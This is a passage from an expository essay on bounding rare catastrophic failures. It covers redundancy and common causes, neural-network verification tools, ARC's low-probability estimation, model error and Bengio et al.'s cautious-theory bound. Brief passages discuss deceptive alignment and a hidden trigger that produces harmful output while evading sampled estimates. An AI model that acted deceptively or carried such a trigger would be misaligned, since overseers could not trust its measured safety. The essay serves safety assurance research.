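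Capucci and Myers (2026), both funded by ARIA, study certificates of stability in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. A Lyapunov function is a score that falls as a system returns to rest, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. Suppose two parts have scores V₁ and V₂ that each fall at a rate equal to their own value, but the movement of part 1 also pushes V₂ up at a rate of κV₁. The sum V₁ + V₂ then falls at a rate of (1 − κ)V₁ + V₂, so the combined system is still stable if κ is below 1. Capucci and Myers call such an allowance *slack*. The slacks of successive connections add up, so an engineer has to check that the total isn't too large.

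Their rules give no probability bounds, and they leave supermartingale certificates to future work. In simple cases, rules for combining these certificates are easy to write down. If V₁ and V₂ are supermartingale certificates for two parts, and each stays valid whatever the other part does, then V₁ + V₂ is a certificate that neither part fails. Its starting value is the sum of the two risk bounds, so this is equivalent to the risk budget. The product V₁ × V₂ gives a much smaller bound on the chance that *both* parts fail, provided that a failed part stays failed and the random steps of the two parts are independent.

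### Two channels that fail once in a thousand

Engineers build in redundancy so that they can multiply small probabilities. Suppose a protection system has several channels, any one of which can prevent a disaster, and each fails on one demand in 1,000. (A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act.) The chance that they all fail depends almost entirely on how their failures are related:

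| Relation between the failures | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables every channel | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Unknown | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |

In the middle row, the shared cause occurs with probability 1% of 0.001, or 10⁻⁵. The remaining failures have probability 0.00099 in each channel, and two of them coincide with probability 9.8 × 10⁻⁷. A third channel makes this coincidence rarer but doesn't make the shared cause less likely. If nothing is known about how the channels' failures are related, extra channels don't lower the bound at all, as with the four power lines that a verifier analysed separately.

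To certify that a three-channel system fails no more than once in a million demands, an engineer must show that no more than about 0.1% of failures are shared. By the rule of three, this takes 3,000 failures of one channel with no shared failure among them, or about 3 million test demands if the channel fails once in 1,000. Testing the whole system would take no more demands than this, as Butler and Finelli had argued.

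Programs are likely to share failures even when they are written independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written programs also fail independently, using 27 versions of a program that programmers at two universities had written from the same specification. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, report that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that several failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

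This fits Butler and Finelli's view that programmers make mistakes on the same hard cases. Suppose two versions of a program are written separately, 1% of demands are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on no others. Each version then fails once in 1,000 demands. If the versions fail independently on the hard demands, both fail on 1% of them, which is one in 10,000 of all demands. That is a hundred times the rate of one in a million that independence across all demands would give.

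Having several versions can still help a great deal. In this example, the second version cuts the risk by a factor of ten. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, point out that Airbus's flight control systems, which use diverse software, have flown for a very long time with apparently no critical failure. But engineers have no way to calculate the benefit for a particular system in advance.

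Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with generating many of them. There is even less reason to expect these versions to fail independently than those written by human programmers. Versions written by one model come from the same training, so a misunderstanding in one is likely to recur in others.

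### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplication is justified. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody would believe it has no faults, so the requirement was a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

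For such a pair, they consider the probability that the simple channel is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail:

probability that both fail on a demand ≤ probability that the complex channel fails × probability that the simple channel is imperfect

Two ordinary programs' failure rates can't be multiplied, because a hard demand can make both fail together. But whether a channel is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If the complex channel's probability of failure and the simple channel's probability of imperfection are both known, seeing the complex channel fail on a given demand gives no new information about whether the simple one is perfect. The bound also conservatively assumes that the simple channel, if imperfect, fails whenever the complex one does.

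The two probabilities need different evidence. Random testing can support a failure rate of one in 1,000 or even one in 10,000 for the complex channel. For the simple channel, engineers rely on formal proof, and Littlewood and Rushby think that a probability of imperfection of about one in 1,000 is defensible. They assign most of that probability to specifications that don't express what the engineers meant and to gaps between the verified design and the running code, and only about one in 10,000 to a fault in the proof software.

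In practice nobody knows either probability exactly, and doubts about them can be linked. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the developers misunderstood the task. If they did, both probabilities are 0.1; otherwise both are zero. Each probability averages one in 1,000, and multiplying those averages would give one in a million, but the product actually averages one in 10,000. This is the same arithmetic as for the hard demands.

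Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate term C, the probability that both channels are certain to fail. The bound becomes roughly C plus the product. British guidance for nuclear systems recommends that nobody claim less than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. With one in 1,000 for each channel, the total is

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Improving both channels tenfold would reduce the product to 10⁻⁸ and leave the total just above 10⁻⁵. Under this guidance, improving the channels further cannot bring the bound down to one in a million per demand. The system can still meet a yearly limit if demands are rare. With one demand every 20 years, the risk is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per year.

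C and the probability of imperfection are both an expert's degrees of belief, so these figures aren't sound upper bounds in the sense used for world models. A proof makes imperfection less likely, but the final number still depends on how much people trust the proof's specification.

The extra channel can also act when it shouldn't. At a reactor, an unnecessary shutdown is expensive but safe, but a backup that can switch off a power grid might cause the blackout it is meant to prevent.

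### Shared causes in an open world

A verifier can handle a shared cause by including it in the model. Suppose a severe storm occurs on one day in 1,000. Each of two power lines fails with probability 0.1 on a stormy day and 0.00001 on any other day, and the lines fail independently given the weather. Averaged over all days, each line fails with probability 0.00011, and squaring this gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. But both lines fail with probability 0.01 on a stormy day, so the true joint risk is about 10⁻⁵, more than 800 times higher. If the model includes the weather, the verifier can multiply the lines' failure probabilities within each kind of weather, then add the results, weighted by how often each kind occurs. This gives the correct answer while still treating the lines as separate parts.

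This takes much more work as the list of causes grows, since 20 causes that may each be present or absent have about a million combinations. It also covers only the listed causes, and the list may omit a faulty batch of insulators used on both lines or a bad software update sent to both lines' protection devices. Littlewood and Rushby note that even careful designs contain hidden common assumptions. For example, engineers often assume that several channels reading one signal will all get the same value, but each may get a different value if the signal is slightly outside its specification.

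Copies of the same neural network have the same flaws, so an input that makes one fail will usually make the others fail too, and a vote among them gives little protection. An AI system that checks another may also have the same blind spots if the two were trained similarly.

Another obstacle is that some interfaces are hard to specify. The controller in the opening example sends its device only two kinds of signal, and a small machine can check their order. An AI assistant that reads web pages and writes to people has no such short list of signals. A useful assumption might be that no message ever persuades an operator to turn off a safety system, but nobody knows how to express that as a property a small machine can check. Allowing every possible message and reaction would raise the bound to 1, as it does when a grid operator may switch off every line.

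Engineers can sometimes narrow the interface between parts. Suppose an enormous neural network controls a power grid but can affect it only by choosing output levels from a fixed range. The verifier of the grid can then assume the worst about those choices and ignore the network. This gives a useful bound only if the grid can tolerate every sequence of permitted choices. If some sequences would cause a blackout, the verifier has to show that the network rarely produces them.

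## Can the probability of rare neural-network failures be bounded?

To show that a grid controller rarely chooses a dangerous sequence of power levels, a verifier has to know how often the controller's neural network produces unsafe outputs. In the simplest version of the problem, the network runs only once, its inputs (such as sensor readings) follow a known probability distribution, and the safety specification lists the unsafe outputs. The verifier has to bound the probability that a random input leads to one of them. Researchers have computed sound bounds for networks with about five inputs and a few hundred neurons, but they have only estimates for language models.

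### Safe, unsafe and undecided boxes

The main method is *branch and bound*. The verifier starts with a box containing every possible input and calculates limits on what the network can output anywhere in it. If the outputs within those limits are all safe or all unsafe, the verifier classifies the box accordingly. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats the process on each half. It can stop at any time and report the total probability of the unsafe and undecided boxes as its upper bound, as in the earlier adding-up method. When the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities that each input falls within its side of the box.

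Tighter bounds on the output mean fewer cuts. Many networks are built from ReLU neurons, which output x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, one network might compute ReLU(x) − x/2 for x between −1 and 1, so its output is always between 0 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic puts ReLU(x) between 0 and 1 and x/2 between −0.5 and 0.5, which gives a range from −0.5 to 1.5. A *linear relaxation* instead encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2 and never below x/2, and subtracting x/2 from both lines gives the exact range, 0 to 0.5. If outputs above 1 are unsafe, interval arithmetic can't rule out an unsafe output, but the linear relaxation proves the whole box safe.

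In a larger network, the gaps between the lines build up from layer to layer, so large boxes usually stay undecided. In a smaller box, more neurons stay on one side of zero, where the ReLU is a straight line and the relaxation is exact.

But a box on the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs stays undecided no matter how good the limits are. With d inputs and boxes of width w, the boundary typically crosses about 1/w^(d−1) boxes. Each has a volume of w^d, so their total volume is about w. Making the undecided part ten times smaller therefore takes about 10,000 times as many boxes for five inputs, and ten million times as many for eight.

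Rare failures can still be easy to bound if they lie close together. Suppose a network takes five numbers, each uniformly random between 0 and 1, and the unsafe inputs form a small cube with sides 0.063 long and a probability of one in a million. If the verifier can quickly rule out the rest of the input space, about 100,000 boxes along the cube's surface are enough for a bound of two in a million. If the unsafe inputs instead form a thin, slanting sheet across the whole space, with the same total probability, the boxes must be about a millionth wide, and covering the sheet takes about 10²⁴ of them.

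### Counting unsafe inputs

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) gave each input a fixed number of decimal places, so that a verifier could count the unsafe inputs. They proved that this counting problem is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Their exact counter took more than three hours for networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons, and didn't finish within 24 hours for similar networks with five or ten inputs.

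They also developed a faster randomised method. It splits the input region in two, keeps one part at random, and repeats this until the remaining region is small enough to count exactly, then scales the count up to the whole region. It runs this whole process 350 times and takes the lowest result as a lower limit on the share of unsafe inputs. The same procedure gives a lower limit on the share of safe inputs, and so an upper limit on the share of unsafe ones.

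Marzari and colleagues estimated the share of unsafe inputs for ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. Their method took about four hours per network and gave intervals 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points wide, with at least 99% confidence. For one network, the interval was 2.35% to 5.22%.

The method can't certify small probabilities with these settings. To reach 99% confidence, it multiplies every result by a safety factor of 0.986, so even a perfectly safe network would get an upper limit of about 1.4% on its probability of failure. Lowering that limit to one in a million at the same confidence would take about 5 million repetitions instead of 350.

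### Sound bounds for small networks

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) avoids the confidence parameter. At each step, its tool works on the boxes with the highest probability. The paper proves that the tool's bounds are sound and, under mild conditions, converge to the true value, but the implementation doesn't account for rounding errors in the probabilities.

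They tested the tool on three ACAS Xu networks with uniformly random inputs. An output counted as unsafe if the network rated "clear of conflict" as the worst advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. The table gives the upper bounds the tool reached on a desktop computer without a graphics processor.

| Network | Exact share of unsafe inputs | Bound after 10 s | Bound after 1 min | Bound after 1 h | Tightness after 1 h |
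|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 1.43% | 2.92% | 2.26% | 1.75% | 1.2 |
| N4,9 | 0.15% | 3.31% | 1.55% | 0.29% | 1.9 |
| N5,8 | 2.20% | 4.13% | 3.10% | 2.57% | 1.2 |

After an hour, all three bounds are less than twice the true value, but these failures are at least a thousand times more common than one in a million. For N4,3 and N5,8, running the tool 60 times longer made the undecided part only 2.6 times smaller, close to the factor of 2.8 that the calculation for five inputs predicts. At that rate, reducing the undecided part for N4,3 from 0.63% to one in a million would take over 100 billion years.

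The exact figures come from a separate counting tool, which took between 4.5 and 12.5 hours per network. Counting eventually ends because the inputs have a fixed number of decimals, so the tool can't subdivide them forever.

Sampling is much faster for networks this small. A computer can run one 14 million times in seconds, enough to bound a risk at one in a million with a δ of one in a million. Boetius and colleagues argue that high-risk applications should have bounds that are certain to hold. That certainty is the main benefit of the extra computation for a single run of a small network with known input probabilities.

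The number of inputs limits their tool more than the number of neurons does. In another test, it checked whether networks that predict a person's income favour one sex. For networks with ten neurons, it finished within 30 minutes with up to seven inputs but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. With four inputs, networks of up to 10,000 neurons took about as long as small ones. But the larger networks were no better at predicting income, so their boundaries may have been no more complicated.

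### How large are the networks that verifiers can handle?

Verifiers can handle much larger networks if they only have to check whether *any* input in a given box produces an unsafe output. If none does, the probability of an unsafe output within that box is zero. A verifier could then bound the probability of an unsafe output over all inputs by adding up the probability of the inputs outside the boxes proven safe.

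An annual competition tests tools on questions of this kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The next table describes some of the networks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | What the verifier has to check |
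|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advice in ten kinds of encounter |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Same answer when someone rewords a sentence |
| Power-flow predictors | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Grid limits roughly met when demand changes slightly |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same label when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Same label when selected pixels change slightly |

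The largest network, VGG-16, makes the tools look more capable than they are, because only 18 questions were about it and some of those allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers use the same basic design as today's language models, but they have only two or three layers and label about 60% of images correctly. The sentence classifiers work on the output of a separate language model that the verifier doesn't examine.

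Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but makes it less accurate. In one set of experiments for the competition, networks trained this way labelled about 84% of small photographs correctly. For 60% to 66% of all the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stayed correct when every colour value changed by up to 2/255. On a harder set of images, the best networks were right only 42% of the time, and the verifier could certify about 28% of the images for changes of up to 1/255.

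Combining proofs about single images also doesn't give a useful probability bound. A box around one image that lets each of its 3,072 colour values change by one step out of 255 contains at most one in 10⁵⁹³² of all possible images. Only a tiny fraction of possible images are realistic, but nobody knows how to cover nearly all of the realistic ones with a manageable number of boxes.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and another did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, came second and made no such errors. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to supply a proof whenever they report that a property holds.

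A learned world model is much harder to verify than one run of an image classifier, because it runs repeatedly, with new random numbers at each step. If a grid model uses just one random number for each four-second decision, a simulated year has nearly 8 million random inputs. Boetius and colleagues' tool ran out of time with eight random inputs. Neural certificates avoid following whole runs, but so far they have done this only for systems with a few variables.

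Bounds for frontier language models are even further off. The largest open-weight models have about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. A prompt of 100 tokens (pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms. A model working as an agent also runs thousands of times on a single task, and each output affects what it reads next.

### Estimating the risk without a proof

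The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies theoretical problems in AI safety, wants to estimate these probabilities without proving a bound. Its *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If we can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million runs, while observing a single catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

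Probabilities far below one in a million matter partly because the inputs in use may differ from those in the test. If no input is more than a billion times as likely in use as in the test distribution, the probability of catastrophe can rise by at most a factor of a billion. A probability of 10⁻¹⁸ in the test would then be at most 10⁻⁹ in use, but a probability of one in a million could rise to 1.

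In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this kind of estimation on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew prompts from known distributions and estimated how often the model would choose a particular next token, using tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They first found the approximate true values by running each model about 4 billion times. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would usually have missed the token.

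They compared four methods:

- Two used importance sampling. One made tokens more common in the prompts if they seemed to favour the target output. The other moved through the space of prompts at random, with a preference for those that favoured the target.
- One fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then read off the probability that the target would come first.
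- One split the model's internal activations into two parts that it treated as independent, then combined parts from different prompts to create many artificial samples.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and all the methods beat plain sampling. But importance sampling needs to find prompts that produce the rare output or come close to it. Wu and Hilton consider behaviour hidden behind a cryptographic hash, like the blackout in the earlier example. No search is likely to find the input that triggers it. An estimator that detected the hash could treat its output as random and estimate the probability at about 10⁻⁷⁷.

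Probability estimates could also be used in training. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and then train the model to behave well on them. If they can't find such an input, they could still train the model so that the estimated probability of bad behaviour falls. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests this as a possible remedy for deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training but would act differently once it had the opportunity.

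### Matching sampling

In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton said that the researchers had since moved from language models to simpler networks with random weights. They are working on a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. It holds that every network has a short explanation of its structure that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can in the same time.

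The algorithm has to be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure. The term has no formal definition yet, but the Alignment Research Center gives an example. Suppose an estimator tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the network outputs 1 for each. A sampling method would estimate that the average output is about 1. If the known structure suggests an average of 0, a mechanistic method would estimate 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no reason for the other inputs to behave like those 100.

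The explanation doesn't have to make sense to people and may be as large as the network itself. The method is practical only if a program can find the explanation. The researchers hope a program can build it while the network trains, using no more than about as much compute as the training itself.

Mechanistic methods that only match the accuracy of random sampling would not be enough for rare failures. If a failure has probability p, an estimate from N random runs typically has an error of about √(p/N). For a one-in-a-million failure and 10,000 runs, the error is about one in 100,000, ten times the probability itself. The centre expects mechanistic methods to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because these networks have a lot of structure to exploit.

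So far, the results are for simpler problems. In 2025 the centre found mechanistic methods that compete with sampling at estimating the permanent of a random matrix and the share of settings that make a random logical formula true. The methods only have to give good estimates for typical random cases, so they don't conflict with the hardness of exact counting.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* extended this in 2026 to *multilayer perceptrons*, networks in which each layer feeds the next. For wide networks with random weights, its estimates were much more accurate than those from sampling, and it also showed that the method can estimate low probabilities. The algorithm passes an approximate probability distribution through the network layer by layer, without running the network on any particular input. It describes the distribution by its *cumulants*,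 a series of numbers that begins with the mean and variance. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so a few cumulants can describe the result well. Training can create dependencies between neurons that this description leaves out.

### Can an estimate replace a bound?

The argument for estimates is that a proof has to rule out every possible coincidence in a network, even if there is no reason to expect one. This may be impossible for a network that contains a hash function, whereas an estimator can assume that the hash behaves randomly unless there is evidence otherwise. Such an assumption is often reasonable, and an estimator that makes it doesn't have to cut the input space into boxes, so it might scale to networks far too large for branch and bound.

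The assumption can also be badly wrong, as it can for redundant channels. If the three conditions in the centre's example always occur together, the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is a trillion times too low. Mechanistic estimates don't bound this error for a particular network. The matching sampling principle wouldn't bound it either, because it concerns the average error over many randomly chosen questions.

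Deliberately hidden behaviour is an especially hard case. Suppose that in ordinary use the average score for a harmful output is six standard deviations below the level at which the model would choose it. A bell curve fitted to these scores puts the probability of the harmful output at one in a billion. Suppose also that the model has a trigger that appears in one prompt in 100,000 and always produces the harmful output. A sample of 65,000 prompts has about a 52% chance of missing the trigger, in which case the estimate would be 10,000 times too low.

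Training a model against an estimate may make the estimate less reliable, because training rewards any change that lowers the estimate, whether it removes the harmful behaviour or only exploits an error in the estimator. Training against a sound upper bound doesn't have this problem, because the true probability can never exceed the bound. Under the plan in Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, developers would train the model until its estimated rate of catastrophe was acceptably low, so the plan calls for an estimator that stays accurate under adversarial pressure.

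Sampling can catch some of these errors, because 3 million runs without a failure limit the risk on the test distribution to one in a million, whatever the estimator reported. Checking an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ this way would take 3 × 10¹⁸ runs. Structural estimates would be most useful for probabilities too small to check by sampling, so developers would have to rely on the method itself in those cases.

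## What is the bound worth if the world model is wrong?

A certified bound on the risk of a blackout applies to the grid in the world model, and the real grid may behave differently. The model may leave out a cause of failure, contain a wrong number, or treat failures as independent when they are not. *Model error* is any difference between the model and the real grid that affects the probability of harm.

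Suppose a verifier has certified a bound of one in a million on the yearly risk of a blackout. The engineers think there is a 1% chance that the world model has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the yearly risk is 1%. The possible flaw then adds 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000, to the risk, which is a hundred times the certified bound.

### When the argument is less reliable than its conclusion

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied this reasoning to scientific reports that give tiny probabilities for disasters. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the report's argument is sound, then

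P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe given that its argument is sound. In the paper's example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The total risk is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

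For the grid controller, the total depends on the certified bound as follows.

| Certified bound | Total risk, with a 1% chance of a flaw and a 1% risk if there is one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| One in 10,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One in a million | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One in a billion | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ |

Model error adds little to the risk when the bound is 1%, but it makes up almost all of the risk when the bound is one in a million. Making the one-in-a-million bound a thousand times lower would reduce the total risk by only 1%.

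Ord and colleagues argue that when a report gives an extremely low probability, a flaw is more likely to mean the risk is higher than lower, because practically any other value is higher. This argument is a little weaker for certified bounds, because a bound from a deliberately pessimistic model can hold despite many small errors. Engineers therefore need to count only the flaws that could mean the real risk is above the bound.

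Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that top journals get. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results. These figures are only a rough guide to how likely a carefully built world model is to be seriously flawed, but they make a probability of one in a million hard to believe.

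A machine-checked proof removes most errors of calculation, but it can't correct a model that leaves something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model omitted a reaction of lithium-7.

The best-studied cases come from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists calculated that the chance of it producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%, far above the bound they calculated.

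The argument did have a gap. It relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be here to notice if it hadn't. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected calculation gave an even lower limit, below one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. For the later Large Hadron Collider, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a black-hole risk below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure that small is almost useless for estimating the total risk.

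Tiny probabilities aren't always suspect. Ord and colleagues mention lotteries, whose organizers must predict probabilities below one in a million. But people build lottery machines to match a very simple model, and every draw tests the prediction on millions of tickets.

Using several independent arguments can reduce the risk that comes from a flawed one. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate. If they were stable, they would probably keep an electric charge, so natural collisions would already have trapped some in the Earth, which has survived. If neutral ones could destroy the Earth quickly, they would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If the grid engineers had two independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of being flawed, both would be flawed with probability one in 10,000. With a 1% risk of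 a blackout in that case, the flaws would add only one in a million to the total risk. But two teams of modellers may rely on the same textbook, and their errors would then be correlated, like the failures of redundant channels.

### A small error at every step

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for model error over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and the verifier has proved that the system is safe in the model, then the system is safe in the real world with probability at least

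(1 − ε)ⁿ

For small ε, the chance of harm is therefore at most about nε. Keeping it below one in a million over 1,000 steps requires an ε of one in a billion. A grid controller that makes nearly 8 million decisions a year needs an ε of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ to stay below the same limit for a year. Both figures assume that the risk under the model is zero. If the certified bound already uses up half the limit, ε has to be half as large.

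ε can be defined as the largest difference between the model and the real grid in the probability of any event at the next step, from any current state. The formula holds under this definition.

The formula is pessimistic because it counts every departure from the model as a disaster. If only one departure in 1,000 led to a blackout, an ε of one in a million would be enough for 1,000 steps. The engineers would then need evidence for the one in 1,000, which has the same role as P(X | not A).

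If the model omits a cause of failure, that flaw is there from the first step, so the chance that the model has such a flaw is the same for any horizon. A shorter horizon does leave less time for the flaw to do damage.

### What data can show

Engineers can write a world model by hand from known physics, or a machine can learn one from data. Dalrymple and colleagues think hand-written models can work for aircraft controllers, but that a system dealing with people or the economy may need a learned one. They rank world models by how much safety the models would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data is near the bottom, at level 1. Level 3 is a model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved to be a sound simplification of physical law.

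By the rule of three, if a disaster doesn't appear in fifty years of grid records, its yearly chance could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. A model trained on those records may put the chance at one in a million, but the records alone can't support that figure, which comes from assumptions built into the model.

With good assumptions, a small amount of data can be enough to estimate a very small probability. In the earlier example of four power lines that each fail on one evening in 100, a few years of records are enough to measure each failure rate roughly. Multiplying the rates gives a one in 100 million chance that all four fail on the same evening. But this calculation assumes that the lines fail independently, and the records don't support that assumption.

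Where the data leave a probability uncertain, the model can give a range, and the verifier then uses the worst value in it. The earlier random walk shows how this affects the bound. It moves up with probability 0.3 and causes harm at +17, and its true risk is 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. If engineers have to estimate the 0.3 from observed steps, they get approximately these bounds at 95% confidence:

| Steps observed | Range for the probability of moving up | Worst-case risk | Ratio to true risk |
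|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 48 |
| 8,100 | 0.29 to 0.31 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 |
| 810,000 | 0.299 to 0.301 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 |

With 8,100 observations, the engineers know the probability to within 0.01, and the walk still fails a one-in-a-million test. With 810,000 it passes comfortably.

But this calculation assumes that the walk only moves up or down by one. If a jump to +17 is also possible, observing 810,000 steps without one shows only that its probability is below about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ per step. The walk lasts about 125 steps, so allowing for jumps adds 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ to the bound, nearly 800 times the 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ calculated without them.

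To bring the total within the limit, the engineers would have to reduce that allowance to 4 × 10⁻⁷, which would take about 940 million observed steps without a jump, or 7.5 million complete walks. Testing without a model needs only 3 million clean walks to establish a limit of one in a million. So in this example, the model reduces the data needed only if the engineers have some other reason to rule out jumps, such as a law of physics.

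### A cautious but plausible theory

Engineers may also be unsure which of several quite different models is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to bound the risk of an action in this case. An AI system would keep a list of *theories*, each a possible world model, and calculate the bound before each action.

They compare the theories to a committee of equally wise experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the others may outvote the expert who is right, but the highest risk that any member predicts is a safe upper bound. In practice, some members are less credible than others, and one who expects disaster from everything would block every action, so the method also takes into account how plausible each theory is.

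It measures plausibility with Bayes' rule. Each theory τ starts with a *prior* probability P(τ). After the system sees data D, the theory has a *posterior* probability P(τ | D), which is proportional to its prior times the probability it assigned to the data. Theories that predict the data well become more probable relative to the others.

In the simpler of two settings, the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution. Let H stand for harm, x for the proposed action and its circumstances, and τ* for the true theory. The cautious theory, τ_c, is the one with the largest value of

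P(τ | D) × P(H | x, τ, D)

Bengio and colleagues prove that once there is enough data,

P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H | x, τ_c, D)

This holds because the true theory eventually becomes the most plausible one. A less plausible theory can then have a larger product only if it predicts more harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much is "enough", so an operator can't tell whether the bound holds yet. The bound can also be very loose for rare harms. If the true risk is one in a million, a rival theory that predicts harm with certainty keeps the bound at 1 until its posterior probability falls below about one in a million.

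In the more realistic setting, observations can depend on each other and on what the AI system does. The true theory's posterior may then go down as well as up, but its inverse never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, the result behind supermartingale certificates, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true theory's posterior never falls below δ × P(τ*). With the same probability, the following bound holds at all times and for all actions:

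P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ max over τ of [P(τ | D) × P(H | x, τ, D)] / (δ × P(τ*))

If δ is 1% and the true theory's prior is one in 1,000, the division multiplies the result by 100,000. Certifying a risk below one in a million would then require the product in square brackets to be below 10⁻¹¹ for every theory. Bengio and colleagues point out that this bound can be far above 1.

They therefore give a better one. The system ranks the theories by their posteriors and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is below δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept, and

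P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ the highest P(H | x, τ, D) among the theories kept

Greater confidence can make the bound looser. A smaller δ requires a smaller α, so the system keeps more theories, and a single theory that predicts a high risk is enough to raise the bound.

For example, suppose there are only two theories of the grid, with equal priors. Under the optimistic theory, the chance of a major blackout is one in a million per day, and under the pessimistic theory it is one in 10,000. After 50 years without a blackout, the pessimistic theory still has a posterior of about 14%, so the bound is still one in 10,000. The system could drop the pessimistic theory after about 146 years if δ is 1%, and after about 400 years if δ is one in a million. The smaller δ is appropriate if the whole guarantee must fail at most one time in a million.

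The true theory must also be on the list with a prior above zero, and a small prior makes the bound much weaker. A common choice is to halve a theory's prior for each extra bit needed to write it down. A theory that takes 1,000 bits, about the length of a long sentence, then has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹. With δ at one in a million, α would have to be below 10⁻³⁰⁷, and the system would have to consider almost any theory that the data hadn't ruled out.

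If the true theory isn't on the list, the guarantee no longer applies. With independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But this closeness depends mostly on common events, so the closest theory may be badly wrong about disasters even if it predicts ordinary days very well.

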